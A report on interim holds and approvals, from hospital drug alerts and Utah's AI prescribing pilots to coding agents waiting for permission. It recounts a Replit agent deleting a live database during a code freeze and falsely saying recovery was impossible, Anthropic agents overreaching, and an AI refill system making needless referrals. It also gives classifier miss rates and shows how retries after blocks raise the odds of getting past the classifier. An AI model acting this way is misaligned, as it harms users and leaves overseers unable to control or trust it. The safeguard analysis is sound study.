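Pharmacists usually phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, but some clinicians kept prescribing the two drugs together. In a trial that began at two hospitals in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, either to this usual practice or to a computer alert that blocked the second drug. (A later summary by Strom and Schinnar (2011), *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, gives 1,971.)

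Clinicians saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, but they gave that reason for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, called the design a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient workaround.

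| | Hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians whose orders met the alert's conditions | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (in the second group, recorded but not shown) | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the hard stop, after adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts. The raw share fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is a less dramatic change than the odds suggest. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

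The trial's ten-minute limit may have exaggerated the hard stop's advantage over a pharmacist's phone call. An alert appears at once, but a pharmacist might phone half an hour later and persuade the doctor to cancel the order, which the trial would have counted as a failure.

In February 2007 the university's ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two received their warfarin one day and three days late. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

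The trial included almost 2,000 clinicians, but the hard stop affected only 52 patients. It delayed treatment for four of them, or about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar don't report how many patients had treatment delayed in the other group, though a pharmacist's call could delay a drug too.

The researchers also did not establish how many bleeds the hard stop prevented. Suppose it keeps 40 of every 100 patients from taking both drugs, and that 5% of patients who take both have a serious bleed. The hard stop then prevents two bleeds and, at the trial's rate, delays treatment for about eight patients. It is worth having if a serious bleed is more than four times as bad as a delay. Most doctors would probably agree that it is when the delay means a day without warfarin, but perhaps not when a critically ill patient goes without an antibiotic.

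The ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it at first questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical. The board agreed to the trial only with monthly monitoring, which later revealed the delays.

I think the alert's main flaw was that it created no case for anybody to review. It blocked the order and left the doctor to phone the pharmacy. If the doctor was called away or took "prohibited" at face value, no pharmacist knew that a patient was waiting. In this report's terms, the alert was a halt. A hold might have avoided some of the delays, because the computer could have stored the order, sent it to a pharmacist and paged a senior doctor if nobody answered within an hour.

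The wording may have added to the problem, because it gave no obvious next step to a doctor whose patient needed both warfarin and the antibiotic. Doctors who wanted the antibiotic were invited to call the pharmacy, but those who wanted warfarin were told to stop the antibiotic first.

The hospitals abandoned the hard stop and went back to the pharmacist's call, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

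Powers and colleagues concluded in a later review that hard stops have an important role but need careful testing for harm and continuous involvement of users, TechTarget reports. In one study they reviewed, clinicians seem to have accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them. In the 2025 review of prescribing alerts, only alerts that interrupt the doctor had support from randomised trials. Studies of passive alerts, which appear on the screen without interrupting, also reported good results, but none of them was randomised.

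A hospital should use hard stops only for the few orders that are almost always mistakes, such as a daily dose of a drug that patients take weekly. For a drug combination that some patients need, the system should automatically send the case to a pharmacist.

### The pharmacist's lock and the emergency list

Many hospitals already hold ordinary drug orders until a pharmacist approves them, as South Dakota requires for first doses. After approval, the dispensing cabinet on the ward adds the drug to the list of drugs a nurse can take out for that patient. In an emergency, the nurse can use the cabinet's *override* to take out drugs from a short list without the pharmacist's check.

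A patient's death at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows how the exception can fail. In December 2017 a nurse there needed Versed, a sedative, for the patient, who was anxious about a scan. The cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. When the nurse couldn't find it, she switched to the override, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

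Federal inspectors found that a pharmacist had approved the order for the sedative about ten minutes earlier, so the override saved no time. A jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022. She had told the state nursing board that staff used overrides every day because a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets. If that is right, delays in the normal process had led nurses to use the emergency override routinely.

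Doctors may need vecuronium within a minute when they put a breathing tube into a patient, so taking dangerous drugs off the emergency list would not be a complete solution. A hospital could instead keep vecuronium in a sealed kit with the breathing tubes, or set the cabinet to require a second nurse. Either change adds a few seconds in a real emergency but makes it much harder to take the drug by mistake.

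A hospital can learn a lot from its override records if it doesn't treat every override as misconduct. Suppose that nurses on one ward used the override 200 times in a month. In 120 cases the order had been waiting for a pharmacist for over half an hour, in 50 a pharmacist had already approved it, and 30 were emergencies. Faster pharmacist review would address the 120 cases, whereas restricting overrides further would only make those patients wait longer. The 50 cases suggest that nurses can't find drugs in the cabinet, perhaps because of brand names. Telling nurses to follow the rules wouldn't speed up reviews or make drugs easier to find.

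### Sepsis alerts, where waiting means no treatment

A drug order comes after a doctor has decided to treat the patient, but other software screens for patients whom nobody has decided to treat. If a program detects signs of *sepsis*, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, it alerts a doctor. The alert stays pending, and the patient gets no antibiotics, until somebody agrees.

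The best-known studies of such a system concern TREWS, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and five hospitals used. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged before they received antibiotics. It compares patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those with a confirmed alert, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

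The result is consistent with faster responses saving lives, and a companion study by Henry and colleagues (2022) found that patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly also had their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner. But nobody assigned patients to a fast or slow response. Doctors confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear, when they already suspect sepsis or when the ward is quiet, and each of these could improve a patient's chances by itself.

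Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have a confusing illness as well as sepsis, and 20% of them die. Suppose also that doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases and 40% of the alerts for the others, but that the speed of confirmation has no effect on whether patients survive.

| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
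|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly have a death rate 4.2 points lower, even though quick confirmation prevented no deaths. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness and other recorded facts, which would remove much of a difference like this one. They could not adjust for things hospitals don't record, such as how puzzled the doctor was. A trial that switched on the alerts in randomly chosen wards would give a much better estimate of the whole system's effect, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of quick confirmation.

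One reason for the software to wait for a doctor, even if delay leads to deaths, is that many alerts are not confirmed. In the study by Henry and colleagues, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts but confirmed only 38% of those they evaluated. If a nurse gave antibiotics at every alert, about six in ten of the treated patients would not have sepsis confirmed by a doctor. Some would have allergic reactions or other side effects, and heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.

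A restricted state is more promising. While the alert waits, a nurse could take blood for tests and have the antibiotic brought to the ward, under a standing order that doctors have approved in advance. The patient then gets treatment sooner if the alert is right, and loses a few millilitres of blood if it is not. The alert also needs an expiry rule that sends it to another doctor if nobody opens it within, say, an hour, because letting it disappear amounts to a decision not to treat.

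### Scans that wait to be read

Software that checks scans for bleeding or blocked arteries also has to wait for a clinician. In the meantime, it moves a suspicious scan up the radiologist's list or messages the doctors who would treat the patient. It usually doesn't issue a diagnosis.

Moving a scan to the front of the list saves more time when the list is longer. If each scan takes six minutes, the move saves about two hours when 20 scans are waiting, but at most 12 minutes when there are two. If the software misses a patient's bleed, that patient waits longer than before.

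Trial results vary. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) studied software that looks for large clots in the brain's arteries and alerts the stroke team on their phones. Four stroke centres in the Houston area switched it on at randomly chosen times, and the time from a patient's arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage et al., 2024) found that software that flagged possible bleeds did not make radiologists faster or more accurate.

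The difference may be because the Houston alerts went straight to people who could start treatment, but the studies also involved different illnesses and hospitals. The maker's figure for how quickly the software analyses a scan is a poor guide to how long the patient waits. A hospital should measure the time from the scan until a clinician opens the flag, and then until treatment starts, and look at nights and weekends separately.

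### Staged release in Utah

Hospitals tend to keep the same interim rule for a type of order for years, but Utah is trying rules that loosen as evidence comes in. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

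In a Utah pilot, an adult patient scans her face with a phone and answers questions about her health. The AI system can choose only from a set of approved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot covers mild to moderate acne, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026).

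In the pilot, the system holds each prescription for the first 100 patients until a physician approves it. For the next 400, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews all of them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. Most prescriptions in this last stage are never reviewed, so they have no interim state and the software's decision is final.

ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage, but *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as promising two independent physicians in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample each month in the third, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The difference between daily and weekly reviews matters for some mistakes. A patient who gets a slightly weak cream can safely wait a week for the correction,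 but a pregnant patient who gets a retinoid cream, which doctors generally advise against in pregnancy, should hear about the mistake the next day.

An older Utah pilot has looser limits on what the AI may prescribe, though the AI only renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The company Doctronic started the pilot in January 2026 with 191 common drugs.

| | Acne prescriptions (Nolla Health) | Renewals (Doctronic) |
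|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | Weekly or monthly sample | 5% to 10% a month |
| Published test for moving on | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, written state approval | Measures listed, without pass marks |

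The renewal plan in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also uses pharmacists as a check. They can see that an AI system issued a renewal and can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians if they are worried.

In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, asked the state to suspend it immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was still reviewing every refill decision. Holding each prescription for review thus gave the state time to hear the board's objections without closing the pilot. The state will no longer be able to make that argument once the pilot moves to its second stage.

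It had not moved seven months after the start, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the other 9%, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

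The system referred the other 28% of requests to a physician. Reviewers thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, about two were renewals that neither physician supported and nine were needless referrals. Needless referrals carry a risk, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while she waits may stop taking them.

### What evidence should permit each step

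Nolla Health's pass mark of 95% is more than Doctronic's agreement published, but a hundred patients is a small test. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run still has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. A system with a true agreement rate of 96%, close to the figure Nolla Health reports from earlier cases, would fail about one time in five. According to DevStyler, another Utah renewal pilot requires over 98% agreement in the first 250 requests, then 99% in the next 1,000.

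The definition of agreement can matter more than the required percentage. Doctronic's results would fail a 95% agreement test if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if either physician's approval was enough. The second definition is lenient because it gives the software two chances at approval. The state should set the definition before anyone sees the results.

It should also hide the software's answer from the doctor until she has made her own choice, at least for a sample of patients. A doctor who sees a reasonable prescription may approve it without asking whether she would have written it. Agreement would then partly measure how readily doctors approve what they are shown, a problem that also affects programmers who supervise AI agents.

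The requirement for no serious adverse events is nearly impossible to fail in the first stage. If such events normally affect one acne patient in 10,000 and a bad system doubles that rate, there is still a 98% chance of seeing none among 100 patients. Even with no events among 500, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. A more useful test would count errors that could have caused serious harm, such as a missed allergy, whether or not they did. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes such a scheme, which rates disagreements between the software and its physicians by medical risk. Early cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

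The total number of patients is a poor guide to the safety of renewals. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the 191 drugs, there would be fewer than two patients per drug. But most will probably take common drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, so there might be hardly any cases for the riskier drugs on the list, such as the blood thinner apixaban. The state could let each class of drug advance to the next stage separately. For example, statins could reach the second stage this year while a physician still approves every renewal of a blood thinner.

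Missing doses of a blood thinner is also dangerous, so a clinic could use a restricted state in which the patient gets a few days' supply at the same dose while the full renewal waits for review. The clinic would not issue this supply if the patient reports bleeding or taking a new drug.

Changing the software weakens the evidence collected before the change. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often physicians found it too cautious. That might be an improvement, but the extra approvals would be the borderline cases, and the old version has no record on those because it never approved them. The company should go back to having physicians review these renewals before they are issued, even if it no longer requires that for ordinary ones.

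Moving to the last stage requires a different kind of evidence, because reviewing a sample protects only the patients in it. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks a random 100. She has a 37% chance of finding no serious mistake, and on average nine of the ten bad prescriptions go unreviewed. Before the state allows the last stage, it should know how often pharmacists and patients notice mistakes by themselves. Physicians can measure this in the second stage, when they review every case, by counting the errors that somebody else had already reported.

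Delays can also harm patients. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Faster renewals would address only part of that, since Pavelle's examples include people who can't afford their drugs. Three months into the pilot, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most of those measurements for later stages. It could start now by recording how long each patient waits for the physician and whether she runs out of tablets in the meantime. Without those records, the state won't know how much harm the hold causes when it has to decide whether to end it.

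The rules should also say when to go back a stage. Utah can change or cancel either pilot at any time, but a trigger agreed beforehand would be quicker than a debate after an accident. For example, one seriously wrong prescription in a monthly sample could immediately restore the requirement for a physician's approval for that drug, while reviewers check the last few hundred patients who received it.

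## AI agents waiting for approval

A physician who checks AI-written prescriptions reviews them one at a time, but a programmer whose coding agent asks before every command may have to answer hundreds of requests in a day. Each request pauses one action, and the pause protects the programmer only if he reads the request and the software then runs exactly what he approved.

### One request from pause to resumption

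Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent on Monday evening to refund everyone who bought a faulty kettle. The agent finds 214 buyers and writes a short program to refund each of them £30 and then email them. The shop requires the manager's approval for refunds totalling more than £1,000, and these come to £6,420.

Cloudflare, which runs other companies' software on its servers, describes in its documentation, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, how such a program can pause and resume. When the program calls the refund tool, the system records the tool's name and exact arguments, here the 214 orders and the amounts, and pauses before the tool runs. The record survives even if the agent shuts down while it waits. The manager finds the request in an app. If she approves it on Wednesday, the system reruns the program from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from its log.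 It then makes the refunds and goes on to the emails.

The log prevents the program from repeating actions. If it had sent an angry buyer a £50 voucher before it paused, restarting without the log would send a second one.

The answer also has to reach the right request. Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Its sample code, *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, gives each request an ID and accepts an answer only if the IDs match. Without that check, the manager's late "yes" to an earlier £40 refund could release the £6,420. The agent uses no computing power while it waits, so a hold of several days costs almost nothing.

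*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, adds that the reviewer needs to see the agent's reasoning, its data and the likely consequences in the same place where she approves or refuses. If the message named only the refund tool, the manager would not know from it that 214 people were about to get money.

### When an approval goes stale

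By Wednesday, customer service has already refunded nine of the buyers. The program still has Monday's list in its log, so it would refund them again, at a cost of £270. Fetching a new list on Wednesday isn't safe either. If a colleague has corrected a product code in the meantime, the new list might include 300 more orders that the manager never saw.

A better design keeps Monday's list and checks each order again just before paying. The program can skip an order that no longer needs a refund, but it has to ask again before adding one. (Skipping is dangerous when the parts of an action depend on each other, as when a program copies records to a new database and then deletes the originals.)

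According to Anthropic, Claude Code has rules that tie an approval to one action. To allow a blocked command, the user's message must name the specific thing that makes the command dangerous. For example, permission to force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, has no effect unless the user names the branch. The approval normally covers that action once. If another program alters a command after the safety check, Claude Code can refuse to run it.

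The same principle applies to commands whose effects can't be determined in advance. For example, a command may delete whatever folder a variable refers to. If the variable's value is unknown, Claude Code's safety check blocks the command until the agent writes out the actual path.

Approving every routine command is tiresome, so many systems let people approve a pattern of commands in advance. AWS accepts these approvals if each one covers a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. It advises against approving all future operations of a given type, because no person would then review any of them.

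### Telling an agent to wait

A user can also tell the agent to wait. The best-known case of an agent ignoring such an instruction was in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating its agents' development databases from live ones, which protects live data even if an agent ignores an instruction.

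Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a project. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Nobody had told these agents to wait, but they went beyond what the user had asked for. A system that holds only the actions a user has thought to forbid would not have held these actions.

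In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier screens commands and can enforce conditions that a user sets in conversation. If a user tells the agent to wait for her review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments until she lifts the condition, even if the agent concludes that it has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and in a long session the software may condense the conversation and lose her message. Anthropic therefore recommends a written deny rule for anything that must not happen. Such a rule matches the text of a command, so it may miss the same action in a different form. For a firmer checkpoint, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the whole command.

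Developers also train models in how to treat people who want to stop them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, asks the model not to undermine people who are legitimately acting as a check on it, such as someone telling it to stop an action, even when the model is confident that it is right. It also says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", because excessive caution has real downsides. An agent that followed both principles would leave the refunds alone until the manager answered, but would continue with the rest of the job.

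OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also lists staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). Under this guidance, the shop's agent could word the emails without asking, but it should be much more careful about sending the money.

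Anthropic's principles cover what a model should do when a person steps in, and OpenAI's cover what it may decide before then. Both sets of principles depend on training, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as they intend. The refund tool should therefore stay locked while the review is pending, whatever the model has learned.

### Time-outs in agent software

Most agent software leaves the time limit to the developer, but the documentation includes examples and defaults.

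| System | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's expense example | 7 days | The request ends with an error, and the system does not process the expense |
| Temporal's sample agent | 5 minutes | The system cancels the action |
| AWS's guidance | The developer decides | A second reviewer gets the request, or a safe fallback applies, typically blocking the action |
| Claude Code's auto mode, deletion of a critical folder | 2 minutes | The software refuses the deletion, and the agent keeps working |
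| The same deletion, if the user has written a rule to be asked | None | The request stays open |
| Claude Code in Manual mode, started by a script | None | The software refuses at once, unless a rule or another program approves |

Five minutes suits a demonstration but would be far too short for a manager who has gone home. Cloudflare's documentation also shows a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24 hours, which fits a seven-day limit better. The code in its time-out example reports that it is escalating to a manager but then stops with an error, so a developer who copies it still has to write the escalation.

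Nearly all of these systems eventually refuse the action if no one approves it. That suits refunds and deletions, which the agent or the user can try again later, but it would be the wrong fallback for an agent that runs the cooling in a vaccine storage facility.

A technical limit can also end a hold by accident. AWS's service for running agents regularly checks that each agent is responding, and ends the session if the agent doesn't respond for 15 minutes. An agent that does nothing but wait for a reviewer can fail this check, so AWS tells developers to run the wait in the background.

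The two-minute limit in Claude Code applies to commands that would delete something like the user's home folder. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is present can take as long as she needs. If three such requests in a session go unanswered, the software treats the user as absent and immediately refuses later ones until she sends a new message. This is a simple way to distinguish a slow reviewer from an absent one, and it avoids a two-minute pause at every attempt.

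### What an agent can do in the meantime

Suppose a programmer starts an agent on six hours of work at 10 pm. At 11 pm the agent needs permission to change the structure of the live database, but the programmer is asleep until 7 am. Three of the remaining five hours of work depend on the programmer's answer.

If the agent stops completely, it will finish at noon. If it spends the night on the two hours of work that don't depend on the change, it will finish at 10 am. It could also make the change on a copy of the database and finish all the remaining work there by 4 am. At 7 am, the programmer can look at a tested result and apply it in a few minutes. If he refuses the change, three hours of computing time are wasted, but the live database is unchanged.

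Customer data can also leak from a copy, and the copy may be too small or too old to reveal a problem. It must also be disconnected from outside services. If the shop's agent tested its refund program on a copy of the order list while connected to the real payment service, it would issue real refunds.

While the refund request is pending, the agent can also do the reversible steps, such as drafting the emails and checking the buyers' addresses. It should not send the emails, because if the manager then refuses the request, 214 people will be expecting money.

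Software teams can already postpone review until the end of a long task by having an agent put its work into a *pull request*, a proposed change that stays separate from the main code until somebody merges it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three pull requests in the morning. Zhou could review the work before any of it reached the product. This works well for code because a proposed change has no effect until someone accepts it, but a payment or an email takes effect once it is sent.

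Looking for a safer route is the riskiest of these options because the alternative may not be safer. Moving a folder to a recycle bin is safer than deleting it, but some alternatives are not an improvement. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an agent at the company failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A safety check stopped the agent and asked the user what to do.

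### How auto mode handles a blocked action

Whenever Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it has the agent look for another approach. Anthropic released the mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Most file reads and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo later, run unchecked. A classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run.

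In the March design, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. When it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and brings in the user.

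Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| | Benign actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data theft missed, of 1,000 simulated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions would include ten dangerous ones. Both checks together would block about eight of those and 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. The quick check alone would block one more dangerous action, but also about 850 harmless ones. Even 40 mistakes would be intolerable if each one ended a night's work. In auto mode, the agent usually only has to make one more attempt after a mistaken block, so a high rate of mistakes is tolerable.

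The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

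Auto mode has changed since March. Originally, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit on blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. A misunderstanding about one server therefore no longer stops a whole night's work.

The change also removes a safeguard. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous attempts and each attempt were independent, an agent would have a 43% chance of getting at least one past the classifier in three attempts, and a 98% chance in 20. The real figures are probably lower because repeated attempts at the same goal tend to look alike, but the risk still rises with every attempt. Developers who leave agents running overnight could set their own limit on attempts.

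The classifier also now never approves some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user has written. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. If the safety check runs on Anthropic's servers and returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code refuses the action.

The classifier has also become better at catching deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with invented attacks inside real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything an ordinary agent would attempt, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the 17% for real overreach.

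A second outside test provides less evidence about the classifier. None of 720 attempts to hijack three recent Claude models through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of the attacks.

### How well people review each request

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it published evidence that asking people every time works badly. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, up from the 93% reported in March. Like doctors' high override rates, this approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe.

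Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice dangerous permission requests. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at some point in each session the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

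From the published counts, one can work out how the two sets of answers overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Human review of this quality adds almost nothing to what the classifier catches. It might add more if people saw far fewer requests, but the study did not test this.

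The testers did worse in long sessions, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same. *Approval fatigue*, in which people who are asked often start approving without reading, would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different testers. If people who approved quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests than people who read carefully, that difference explains part of the drop.

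Fatigue also can't explain why even fresh testers missed five dangerous commands out of six. They were working on somebody else's project in a test environment, with nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands an owner would catch, although owners could catch several times as many as the testers and still catch fewer than the classifier, which caught 89%.

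Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm because the work is more dangerous, even if manual review works well.

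The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and longer runs without interruption make the product more useful. The experiment is still hard to dismiss because its main result is so large and Anthropic also published the counts that went against the classifier. An independent repetition with programmers working on their own projects would settle most doubts.

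Without auto mode, users often would not review each action carefully. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, even a classifier that misses one in six overreaching actions is a large improvement. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command.

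### Which actions should still wait for a person

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Someone with ten minutes a day for approvals can spend three seconds on each of 200 requests or two minutes on each of five. If the classifier handles the routine commands, that person can spend the time on the five that would do the most damage.

People seem to push back more on bigger requests. When Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but many rejections are probably about taste, such as wanting a different design, so it does not show that users would catch 39% of dangerous plans. Unlike a single command, a plan also doesn't show the user exactly what the agent will run, because the agent hasn't worked that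 out yet. The shop's manager might approve a plan to refund the kettle buyers and still need to see the list of 214 before the money goes out.

AWS recommends dividing actions by risk. Agents could read data freely but would need one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The rule for low-risk changes is hard to apply to coding agents, which make such changes all day. If reviewers were asked about each one, they would start approving them automatically, which AWS warns against. Claude Code doesn't send most edits in the project folder to the classifier, which seems right where version control can restore the old file.

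AWS and Anthropic also disagree about how to sort the actions. AWS wants to use fixed rules, because text that an agent reads, such as a web page, could trick a language model into rating a dangerous action as low-risk. Anthropic uses a language model as its classifier but doesn't show it the pages and files that the agent reads, which removes the most direct way to mislead it. Fixed rules are more predictable, but a model can recognise a dangerous command that nobody thought to list. Claude Code uses both, applying the user's written rules first.

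Some of Anthropic's customers don't let agents send messages to other people without human review. Zhou uses auto mode for all coding but reads each comment on a colleague's work before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails. These messages are unlikely to destroy data, but a colleague may read one within seconds, and the agent can't take it back after that.

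## How the interim rule changes people's behaviour

When a coding agent waits for its user, the user loses time but can also end the wait. A customer whose bank has put her payment on hold depends on the bank to hire another fraud investigator, and the bank may lose very little while she waits.

### Who pays for the wait

Suppose a bank holds 99 payments an hour and its investigators can decide 100. As in the earlier queue example, raising capacity to 105 would cut the average time to a decision from an hour to ten minutes, and the average number of payments waiting from about 99 to about 16. If 95% of the payments are honest and each hour of delay costs an honest customer £1, the extra capacity saves customers about £78 an hour, so it is well worth having at a cost of £25 an hour.

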